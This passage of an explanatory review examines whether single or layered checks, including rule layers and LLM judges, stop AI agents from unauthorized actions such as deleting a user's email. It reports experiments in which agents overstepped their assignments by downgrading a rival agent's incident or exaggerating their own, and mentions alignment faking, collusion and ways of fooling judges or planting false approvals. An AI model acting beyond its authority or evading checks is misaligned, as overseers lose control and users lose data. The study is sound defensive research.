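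These figures don't show whether the programs test the right things. To find out, Weng and colleagues had one AI agent work out what each call needed without seeing the code, and another extract what the code enforced. A third agent compared the two, and human reviewers checked the results. The programs did not fully enforce 63 per cent of the 2,699 constraints they needed. Although 82 per cent of the calls had code checks both before and after them, only 5.3 per cent met every requirement. The programs tended to test a reply's format more than whether the action it proposed was allowed.

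This standard is strict because a call fails if even one constraint is incomplete. Most of the gaps were harmless, and only 17 per cent were technically exploitable. The results still help the case for a single check. One check that looks up the approval for a deletion command protects against a missing approval, but two checks of the command's format do not.

Fixing the right check also worked well. Weng and colleagues triggered 38 weaknesses in the agents' software and, for each one, wrote the smallest code change that would enforce the missing constraint. The changes stopped all 38 original exploits and completely closed 23 of the weaknesses.

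The same study contains some evidence for keeping more than one check. In 303 cases, a gap in one place did no harm because a working validator or an independent check stopped the bad value.

### Enforcing delegated authority

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, tested a check that comes close to the ideal. In a simulation, two agents running on the same model each had a security incident to resolve before a deadline. Both needed the same escalation slot, which the system gave to the more severe incident. The software allowed each agent to change either incident, but each agent's written assignment covered only its own. An agent could win the slot by lowering the severity of the other's incident, which Kanchi counts as a crossing.

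Without a check, crossings occurred in 3 of 40 runs with GLM-5, 27 of 40 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24 of 40 with DeepSeek V3.2. Kanchi then added code that refused any action on an incident outside the agent's assignment, and crossings fell to zero for all three models. Kanchi calls this result true "by construction", because the code refuses exactly the actions that the experiment counts as crossings. The zeros therefore confirm that the code works as written, but they are not evidence that the approach would work for a less exact rule.

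The effect on legitimate work is more informative. With the check, both agents finished their tasks in all 40 runs with every model. Without it, both finished in only 16 runs with Sonnet 4.5 and 21 with DeepSeek. The check was done in code, needed no extra model calls and added no delay. An LLM judge with access to the assignments also stopped every crossing, but it needed 10 to 30 calls per run, at a median of 0.82 seconds each.

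An email assistant would probably gain less. In the simulation, blocking an agent protected its rival's work, but an email assistant has no rival. The code's check was also easy because every incident had one clear owner and the list of assignments was correct. Kanchi did not test unclear or changing assignments, which would be closer to consent. If an owner approved a deletion in conversation but nobody recorded the approval, an equally strict check would block the deletion.

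Newer models may need such a check less often. Without one, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 made no crossings in 100 runs of Kanchi's tests. But in explaining their restraint, they mostly cited harm or unfairness to the other agent, and seldom the limits of their assignment. A model that reasons this way might still delete 400 messages without approval if it thought the owner would benefit.

The check also left agents one way to do harm, which was to exaggerate the severity of their own incident to take the slot from the other agent. Neither the code nor the judge stopped this, because it was within the agent's assignment. It caused a missed deadline only once, in a run with the judge. The email assistant could do something similar by telling the owner that her mailbox will stop working tonight unless she approves the deletion. If she believes this and approves, the command will match the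 consent record.

### Where a single check falls short

One check just before execution can be enough if code can evaluate the rule exactly from reliable data, every action passes through the check, and nothing alters the command afterwards. A rule against deleting any message that has no entry in the consent record can come close to meeting these conditions. The broader rule against acting without a person's consent is harder to enforce this way.

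An owner may say that "the old newsletters can go" without listing any messages. A model could turn her remark into entries in the consent record, but the final check would apply those entries exactly, even if the model had misread her. An LLM judge could instead interpret the remark just before execution, when it could compare her words with the finished command. But it could also misread her, and nobody could analyse it as completely as Anderson requires.

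Bloomfield and Rushby find the same difficulty with self-driving cars. A guard that must recognise other vehicles needs machine learning itself, so it cannot be as simple as they would like. For such guards they turn to diversity and defence in depth, which a single check was meant to replace.

The owner's assistant could also refuse any deletion without an explicit entry and ask her to confirm the exact messages. This keeps the check simple, but she has to answer more questions, including some she thought she had already answered.

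A check can also fail because its own code is wrong. Weng and colleagues found an example in an optional security feature of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The feature asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the code allows the action. Two later guards would block the action if they received an error, but the feature has already turned the error into an approval. In Skyvern, an agent that operates web browsers, the policy code denied a click in every test run, but the code that performed the clicks never read the decision.

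A careful reader could find errors like these in a small program, so they support Anderson's requirements. They also show why meeting those requirements is important, because if either error had been in the email assistant's only check, nothing else would have stopped an unapproved deletion.

Keeping the program small does not protect it from false data. If the owner withdraws her approval by phone and nobody updates the record, correct code will still allow the deletion. The reference monitor has a similar limit, because Anderson assumes that other measures identify users correctly and protect their communications.

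A designer can reduce this danger without adding a second check by making the one check require two pieces of evidence for large deletions, such as an entry in the record and a fresh confirmation from the owner's phone. One false entry would then not be enough to authorize a large deletion. However, this would make the program larger, and a mistake in the code that combines the evidence could defeat both requirements at once.

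Some harm also happens before there is a final action to check. To decide what to delete, the assistant may read all 30,000 messages, send their contents to another company's model and keep extracts in a log. If the owner never agreed to this, blocking the deletion afterwards does not undo it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that private information can leak through a model's context, its memory, search results and logs, and that each needs different protection.

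The reference monitor can cover part of this, because it checks attempts to read data as well as attempts to change it. For the email assistant, the same small program could check the same consent record whenever the assistant opens a message, sends its text elsewhere or deletes it. This would still be a single mechanism, but it would have to run while the assistant prepares its proposals as well as at the veto stage.

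## The case that duplicated checks create false confidence

Meyer objects to repeated checks because they make software more complex. Other critics think extra checks can cause accidents, partly because they encourage people to trust protection that isn't there. Their evidence comes mostly from nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight.

### Safeguards that cause accidents

In 1966, a piece of zirconium broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. According to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), engineers had installed the piece as an extra safety feature.

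In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that extra warnings and safeguards make a system more complex and may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Perrow thinks accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part spreads quickly to others and leaves operators little time to react.

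Backups also need something to manage them. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, points out that an aircraft with several engines needs sensors and controls to detect which engine has failed and compensate for it. These can fail too, and any backups for them would need managing as well. In 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737 crashed near Kegworth in England after one engine failed and the crew, mistaking which one it was, shut down the working engine.

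Unlike the piece of zirconium, a faulty extra check on the email assistant mostly causes false alarms, but it can still cause a violation indirectly. Suppose the selection stage marks an action as approved, and a programmer lets the veto stage skip its own lookup for marked actions. If the selection stage then approves a deletion by mistake, the veto stage won't block it. An additional LLM judge also has to read the owner's messages, perhaps without her consent.

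Dulac and colleagues find Perrow's criticism of redundancy compelling but his conclusion too pessimistic, because redundancy is the only remedy he considers. They rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Engineers can often remove a hazard or simplify the design instead. For example, connectors that fit only the right socket prevent wiring errors without anyone checking the wires. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct mistakes. A designer could similarly give the email assistant no delete function, or make it wait an hour before each deletion so the owner can change her mind.

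### Failures that spread and failures with one cause

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the facilities less secure. He described three ways redundancy can backfire: one fault can disable all the safeguards, people can relax because someone else is checking, and operators can take more risks because they feel protected.

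Sagan uses aircraft engines to illustrate shared faults, in a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. An extra engine can keep a plane in the air when the others fail, but it can also explode or catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures disable every other engine. If each engine also failed on one flight in ten, an unrealistically high rate that simplifies the arithmetic, and a plane could fly on one engine, it would lose all power on 10 per cent of flights with one engine, 8.2 per cent with two and 11.5 per cent with three. A second engine therefore reduces the risk of losing all power, but a third raises it above that of a single engine. Boeing used a similar analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

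In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems that the pilots needed to steer. Each system had its own backup pumps, power sources and fluid reservoirs. Downer reports that the industry had considered a triple failure impossible and had not trained pilots for one. The false confidence therefore also left the crew unprepared.

Copies of the same software, including copies of one LLM judge, can fail together even if neither damages the other. When the Ariane 5 rocket first flew in 1996, its guidance software produced a number too large for the computer to handle. The computer and its identical backup both shut down for this reason, and the rocket broke up 39 seconds into the flight.

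Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argues that Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy, and distinguishes failures that spread between parts from failures with a common external cause. This matters for the consent rule because an extra part that can destroy the others may increase the total risk, as the third engine does, while one that merely shares their weaknesses usually still helps, though less than people expect. Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, likewise find that redundant parts rarely fail independently, but that adding one generally still makes the system less likely to fail.

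Suppose the email assistant's first check misses 10 of 100 violations. A second check with the same miss rate would let through only 1 of those 10 if its misses were independent of the first check's. If it tends to miss the same violations, it might let through 8. The second check still helps, but a designer who assumed independence would report a miss rate of 1 per cent when the true rate was 8 per cent. Only testing the actual checks can show where the number falls between 1 and 10.

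### Shared weaknesses in AI alignment methods

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to alignment methods, which are ways of training or designing AI systems not to cause harm. They compare a single method that has a 0.01 probability of failure with ten weaker methods that each have a 0.1 probability. If the ten methods failed independently, the probability of all of them failing would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they always failed together, it would be 0.1, ten times higher than for the single method.

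Dung and Mai examine seven methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI rates the outputs using written rules. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering alters the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.

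They then consider which methods might fail under each of seven conditions. Leaving out three combinations that they mark as unclear, their verdicts are:

| Condition | Methods that might fail |
|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't accept the cost of safety, such as weaker performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
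| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with each other | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave generally | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
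| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven conditions. They are also the cheapest to add to current training, so a company could easily use all three and get much less protection than three independent methods would provide. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on methods like these carries a high risk.

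OpenAI lists defence in depth as a core principle of its approach to safety, and Google DeepMind cites it in its plans for preventing misuse. The paper does not establish that any company falls short of this principle, although the online magazine Foom reported that it found leading companies' methods do not satisfy it. The paper leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which could add layers with different weaknesses, and does not examine any company's safeguards as a whole. In an interview with Foom, Dung said there "has not been much systematic thinking" about what defence in depth requires.

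The analysis is also theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. They warn in the text of deception and collusion in iterated amplification, but mark the method as vulnerable to neither in their summary table. More importantly, they count a method as vulnerable if a condition gives it a non-negligible chance of failing. Two methods can share a condition and still fail on different occasions, so the number of shared conditions does not show how often they fail together.

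A reader of Foom's article objected that correlation is the wrong thing to study when the threat is intelligent, because an attacker can make failures coincide that normally would not. The article's author accepted the criticism. For example, a stranger who wanted the email assistant to delete messages could try to mislead the LLM judge and plant a false approval in the consent record on the same day. This would take more work than defeating either check alone, but its chance of success could not be estimated from how often each check misses in ordinary use.

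Dung and Mai still prefer layering several methods to searching for one perfect method, and they would often choose a less reliable method if it had different weaknesses. They consider debate and representation engineering the most promising pair, if developers can make the two work together. By the same reasoning, a mediocre check that reads the consent record would be a better addition to the email assistant than a third excellent judge built on the same model.

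### Checkers who know about each other

Sagan's second danger, which he calls social shirking, arises only when the checkers know about each other. He suggests that engineers tend to overlook it because backup machines, unlike people, are unaware of one another.

NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that the large number of reviewers was part of the problem, since each could assume that the others would look carefully. This is only a guess, and the reviewers may all have been diligent but lacked the same piece of information.

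*Redundant Automation Monitoring* gives better evidence, from an experiment that compared people who monitored an automated system alone with people who shared the job. Those who shared it and expected no feedback on their own performance made fewer cross-checks and found 25 per cent fewer automation failures. Even their combined results were no better than one person's. When people expected individual feedback, they monitored about as well as those working alone, and the teams then did better. So people can become less careful when they share a job, which can cancel the benefit of a second person, but a manager can prevent this by measuring each person's work.

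Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows that the benefit of adding guards depends heavily on how much each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness. In Sagan's model, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then 60 per cent effective each and 84 per cent effective together, but with six guards the combined effectiveness falls to zero. Bunn instead assumes that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current value. Combined effectiveness then peaks at about 92 per cent with five guards and declines only slowly as more are added. If the reduction is 5 per cent, it rises to nearly 100 per cent.

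There was no public data on which version was right. Bunn recommends using mock attacks to find out, and reads Sagan's paper as a warning to think carefully rather than as advice against hiring guards. Guards might even be more effective in larger groups, because people who expect to lose a fight are more likely to run away.

Duplicated checks can make the people around them less careful. A programmer may not test the veto on vague requests because the proposal stage is supposed to handle them, and an owner may approve a list of 400 messages without reading it because two automated checks have already passed it. The rule layer at the veto stage is code, so it gives the same verdict on a deletion whether or not another check has seen it. An LLM judge might become more lenient if its prompt mentions that a person will review its verdict, but a designer can leave that out.

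### Second checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse verifies the drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's result. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that can influence the second, for example by saying "this is 5 milligrams, isn't it?"

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) is a systematic review of 13 studies. It rates only three as good, and only two of those compared error rates. In one, observers watched nurses give 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, and the odds of an error were 56 per cent lower with a double check. The other was a trial with 43 pairs of nurses and a simulated patient, in which researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Double checking caught the wrong dose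 33 per cent of the time and the wrong drug 100 per cent of the time, compared with 9 and 54 per cent for single checking. The trial was too small to give precise estimates, and the two groups handled different drugs, so the review counts it as showing no significant association.

A much larger trial from 1992 covered 129,234 doses on three wards. Double checking reduced recorded errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses, a fall of 29 per cent. A second check that caught only half of the errors missed by the first would have reduced the rate by 50 per cent. But the trial relied partly on voluntary reports, and errors fell on all the wards over its course. Koyama and colleagues conclude that the evidence is insufficient to show that double checking reduces errors or harm. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

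Few of the studies recorded whether the second check was independent, although independence is what should make it useful. In the simulated trial, independent checks caught both planted errors more often than primed checks did.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2020) recorded how nurses checked each dose of medication. Observers watched 298 nurses in a children's hospital give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then looked for errors by comparing the observations with the patients' records.

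Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made an independent check for only 36 of these (1 per cent) and a primed check for 3,296 (92.5 per cent). The second check was incomplete or missing for the remaining 231. Where the policy applied, double checking was not significantly associated with errors. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

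The nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy did not require it, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for those doses. Perhaps people pay more attention to a check they think is necessary. But more careful nurses may also have double-checked more often, in which case the checks themselves would explain less of the difference.

These results show that a hospital can believe it has two checks when it mostly has one check and a confirmation. Koyama and colleagues mention diffused responsibility, where the first nurse relaxes because a second is coming, as a possible cause of poor checks. They also mention inattention and junior nurses' reluctance to correct senior ones, and the error rates are not enough to distinguish these explanations. The 36 cases are too few to conclude much about independent checks.

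For that reason, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices argues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. A later review, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found that nurses often skip or weaken the second check because they are interrupted, have heavy workloads or have no colleague available. It recommends requiring independent checks in higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them.

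An earlier stage can prime an automated check too. If the proposal stage attaches the note "the owner has approved this" to a deletion, an LLM judge at the veto stage may accept the note instead of looking for the approval. Software can withhold the first verdict more reliably than two nurses at a bedside can, by giving the judge only the finished command and the owner's own words. A rule layer that reads the consent record would ignore the note in any case.

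### Taking more risk because a backup exists

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986 after two O-rings, which sealed a joint in one of its rocket boosters, failed in unusual cold. The second ring was a backup, meant to seal the joint if hot gas burned through the first. The night before the launch, four senior managers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor whose engineers had warned about the seals, initially supported a delay. In Sagan's account, all four changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup. They had not considered that the cold would stiffen both rings.

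Sagan calls this overcompensation, in which people take more risk because they believe a safeguard protects them. Many people instead blame pressure to launch on schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA's rules and engineering culture had made such risks seem normal. Sagan replies that following the rules does not explain why nobody pressed harder for a delay. The managers' later statements partly support him, since one recalled that the answer to the engineers' concern was that the second ring would seal.

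The accident also depended on a weakness that both rings shared. If the second ring had worked in the cold, the managers' confidence would have been justified. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, reaches a similar result by simulating Sagan's three mechanisms in a guard force. In the simulation, overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it made the system more vulnerable to shared failures. Because the simulation is built on Sagan's hypotheses, it tests whether they are consistent with each other more than whether they are true.

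Even when every check is code, the people who rely on the checks can become bolder. Suppose a second check halves the email assistant's violations from 10 to 5 per 1,000 requests. If this reassures the owner enough to let the assistant handle 10,000 requests instead of 1,000, violations rise from 10 to 50. She may think the extra work the assistant does is worth it, but the people whose messages it deletes may not. A designer can reduce this danger by limiting the assistant's access regardless of how many checks it has, and by extending that access only after measuring how many violations get past all of them.

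## Whether separate checks miss the same violations

A second check helps less the more its misses overlap with the first check's. To calculate the joint miss rate, which is the share of violations that get past every check, a designer needs each check's miss rate and a measure of that overlap.

### The joint miss rate of two checks

For a randomly chosen violation, let X₁ be 1 if the first check misses it and 0 otherwise, and define X₂ the same way for the second check. The average of X₁ over all violations is the first check's miss rate, p₁, and the average of X₂ is the second check's miss rate, p₂. The product X₁X₂ is 1 only when both checks miss the violation, so its average is the joint miss rate.

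The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance is the correlation, ρ, multiplied by the two standard deviations. For a quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). This gives:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The term p₁p₂ is the joint miss rate if the checks miss independently, and the rest of the formula corrects for overlap in what they miss. The correlation is 0 if a miss by one check doesn't change the probability that the other misses. It is positive if the checks tend to miss the same violations, and negative if they tend to miss different ones.

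For two checks that each miss 10 per cent of violations, the square root is 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 1 per cent if ρ is 0 and 10 per cent if ρ is 1. Even a correlation of 0.2 raises it to 2.8 per cent, nearly three times the rate for independent checks. In the earlier example, where the second check lets through 8 of every 10 violations that the first one missed, ρ is 0.78.

Correlations are hard to compare between pairs of checks, because ρ can reach 1 only if both checks in a pair have the same miss rate. If one check misses 5 per cent of violations and the other misses 20 per cent, the highest possible value is 0.46. At that value, the weaker check misses everything the better one misses, so adding it catches no more violations.

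The formula also assumes that both checks evaluate the same input in parallel. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that safeguards in a real system run in sequence, and that an earlier one can change what a later one receives.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

Checks built by separate teams usually don't fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied systems that run several teams' versions of the same program and use the majority output.

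In their model, each input has a difficulty, θ, which is the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. If two teams work separately, both programs fail on that input with probability θ². Over all inputs, the joint failure rate is:

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be the square of the average failure probability. The actual probability is, on average, higher by the variance of the failure probability across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. So if some inputs are harder than others, programs will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams that wrote them never speak to each other.

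Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25 per cent of tosses. The true figure is 26 per cent, the average of 0.4² and 0.6².

The gap is much larger when a few cases cause most of the failures. Suppose 90 per cent of the email assistant's violations are plain, such as deleting a message the owner said to keep, and a typical LLM judge misses 2 per cent of those. The other 10 per cent depend on a vague remark such as "the old newsletters can go", and a judge misses 82 per cent of those. Each judge then misses 10 per cent of violations overall. Two judges that decide separately on every case would both miss 6.8 per cent, and adding a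 third would lower this only to 5.5 per cent.

Eckhardt and Lee worked through a similar example for programs that fail on average once in 5,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the variation in input difficulty they considered plausible, it would take 17 programs to reach that rate. They had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so the difference between 5 and 17 programs is only an illustration.

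### Methods that differ on purpose

In the model, every program is a draw from the same pool, so an input that is hard for one team is hard for the others. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered what happens if the teams must use different methods, which is called forced diversity. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, and the covariance between the two patterns replaces the variance in the equation. A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, so forced diversity makes it "theoretically possible to do better" than independence, as Littlewood writes in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

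Suppose half of the email assistant's violations depend on what the owner meant and half are hidden in a long list of message identifiers. Suppose also that an LLM judge misses 2 per cent of the violations about meaning and 18 per cent of those in long lists, while a rule layer misses 18 per cent of those about meaning and 2 per cent of those in long lists. Each check misses 10 per cent overall, but together they miss 0.36 per cent (0.02 × 0.18), about a third of the 1 per cent expected if their misses were independent.

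Littlewood and Miller found the best way to distribute different methods among the versions in certain systems that work as long as one version works. A veto has this structure, because a single check that catches the violation is enough to block it. For systems that need two of three versions to work, they found no equally simple rule. Their results show that two checks using different methods can miss the same violation less often than independent checks would, but whether a particular pair does so depends on how their weaknesses overlap.

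### Twenty-seven programs by students

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of these ideas. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program from one specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

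Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was correct on more than 99 per cent of the inputs. Yet at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the same inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the versions had failed independently at their individual rates. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

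About half of the faults involved more than one program, and programs from different universities often failed on the same inputs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for such mistakes, since they had improved it after an earlier experiment. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that compilers and tests remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

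In a later analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to reduce the faults behind correlated failures. The original experiment covered only one problem. Knight and Leveson concluded that a system with several versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation suggests, not that multiple versions are useless.

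### Forty-eight programs by AI agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them.

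Changing the agent software reduced shared failures only a little. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems for which Ron and colleagues could calculate a correlation, 87 (55 per cent) failed on exactly the same inputs. For pairs from the same system, 34 of 52 (65 per cent) did.

Redundancy still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote within each. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group failed 131 times, and 68 per cent of groups never failed.

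One very bad program accounts for much of this improvement. It failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the failures, and without it the average single program would have failed on about 173. The other two programs in a group usually outvote such an outlier. But voting can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

A second experiment from 2026 gave a similar result on a much wider range of problems. According to Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Nogueira and colleagues tested programs by 12 models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs achieved less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or prompt style.

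### What two models can have in common

Ghanem gives a reason AI checks may overlap even more than human programmers do. When related models write, defend and test software, they may inherit the same weaknesses from what Ghanem calls a "shared generative substrate". Two models can have the same training data, base model, tools or prompts, or go through similar training. Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment methods also raised the concern that safeguards may share weaknesses.

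Using judges from different companies is weak evidence that their errors are independent. Companies train their models on overlapping public text, so two judges may both have learned to read "the old newsletters can go" too broadly. The model that proposes the deletion may have learned the same reading.

Ghanem proposes that testers measure this by comparing how often a check misses violations that the system produces itself with how often it misses violations planted independently. If the email assistant's veto misses 30 per cent of the assistant's own violations but only 10 per cent of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and the veto shares weaknesses with the stages before it. The comparison would also show whether violations that get past the proposal check are harder for the veto to catch.

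Ordinary code doesn't share a language model's tendencies, but as Ghanem points out, it catches only the kinds of fault its programmers wrote it to catch. No check can detect a mistake in the standard it applies, such as a false entry in the consent record.

Ghanem calls it a hypothesis that models fail together across building, defending and testing, because nobody had measured this for all three roles. There is now direct evidence on whether checks on AI agents' actions fail together.

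### A rule layer and four judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five checks on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as running a command. Each action was labeled with the correct verdict, and 560 were violations that a check should block. One check, the rule layer, searched the text of each action for 174 patterns. The other four were LLM judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

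Each check could allow an action, warn about it, block it or escalate it to a person. Yang counted a warning as a miss because the action would still run. In the figures below, an escalation counts as a catch unless noted.

The rule layer missed 13.4 per cent of the 560 violations and the Opus judge missed 10.5 per cent. If their misses were independent, we would expect both to miss the same violation 1.4 per cent of the time. Both missed 7 violations, or 1.3 per cent. The Haiku judge also missed 10.5 per cent, so if its misses were independent of the Opus judge's, we would expect both judges to miss 1.1 per cent. Both judges missed 29 violations, or 5.2 per cent.

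Opus missed 59 violations. The rule layer caught 52 of them, and Haiku caught 30. The formula gives a correlation of about −0.02 between the rule layer and Opus, and 0.43 between Opus and Haiku. Adding the rule layer to Opus was more useful than adding Haiku, although the rule layer was less accurate than Haiku on its own.

### Counting the layers

Yang converts these results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent checks, all with the same typical miss rate, that would produce the observed joint miss rate. The typical rate, g, is the geometric mean of the actual miss rates, which for two checks is √(p₁p₂). If n independent checks each miss a share g, together they miss gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to the observed joint miss rate and solving for n gives:

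n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.052, so n is −2.96 / −2.25, or 1.32. For the rule layer and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or 0.119, and the joint miss rate is 0.0125, so n is −4.38 / −2.13, or 2.06. Haiku and Opus together are therefore worth about one and a third independent layers, while the rule layer and Opus are worth about two.

A pair's lowest possible score is exactly 1 if the two checks have equal miss rates, as Haiku and Opus do, and slightly above 1 if the rates differ. If the rule layer had missed everything that Opus missed, their score would still have been 1.06.

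The same pattern appears in other combinations. This table uses Yang's stricter count, in which an escalation is a miss:

| Checks | Violations that all of them missed, out of 560 | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 27 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 |

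On this count, the rule layer plus any one judge let through fewer violations than all four judges together. The last row is much less certain than the others because it is based on only two violations.

A check's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to the other checks. Yang extended the rule layer with patterns for cloud computing, which cut its miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent on the stricter count, but the new patterns caught no violation that had got past any group of three judges. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86 per cent of violations, yet caught a few that three judges had missed. So a designer who wants to improve the email assistant should start with the violations that get past all its current checks, because making one check more accurate may only help it catch violations that the others already catch.

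### Judges from different companies

Pairing judges from different companies seemed to help at first. Pairs of GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge scored 1.40 to 1.57 layers, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude judges. About half of this advantage disappeared when Yang counted escalations as misses. The GPT-5.5 verdicts also came from an older collection with no record of the settings or exact model version.

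Yang therefore added a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, and recorded the version for every call. The DeepSeek judge scored 1.31 to 1.43 with the other judges, or 1.26 to 1.34 on the stricter count, which is close to the range for two Claude judges. It scored about 1.8 with the rule layer. This suggests that adding a different kind of check helps much more than adding a second judge from another company.

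It is unclear why the judges miss the same violations. Yang estimated that hard cases account for 32 to 62 per cent of the overlap, depending on how difficulty and misses are defined. The remedy depends on the cause. If two judges share a flaw from training, a differently trained judge may help. If the email assistant's owner made an ambiguous remark, asking her what she meant will probably help more than adding another judge.

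### What the rule layer's result leaves open

The violations came from three collections. The rule layer missed about 6 per cent of violations in each of the two that its developers had used to tune or repair the rules, but 46 of 87 (52.9 per cent) in the third, which covered areas the rules were not written for, such as cloud services and databases. Similarly, a rule layer written to stop deletions might not stop the email assistant from forwarding the owner's messages to a stranger. A check that misses half of all violations lets through about half of those the other check misses, even if the two fail independently.

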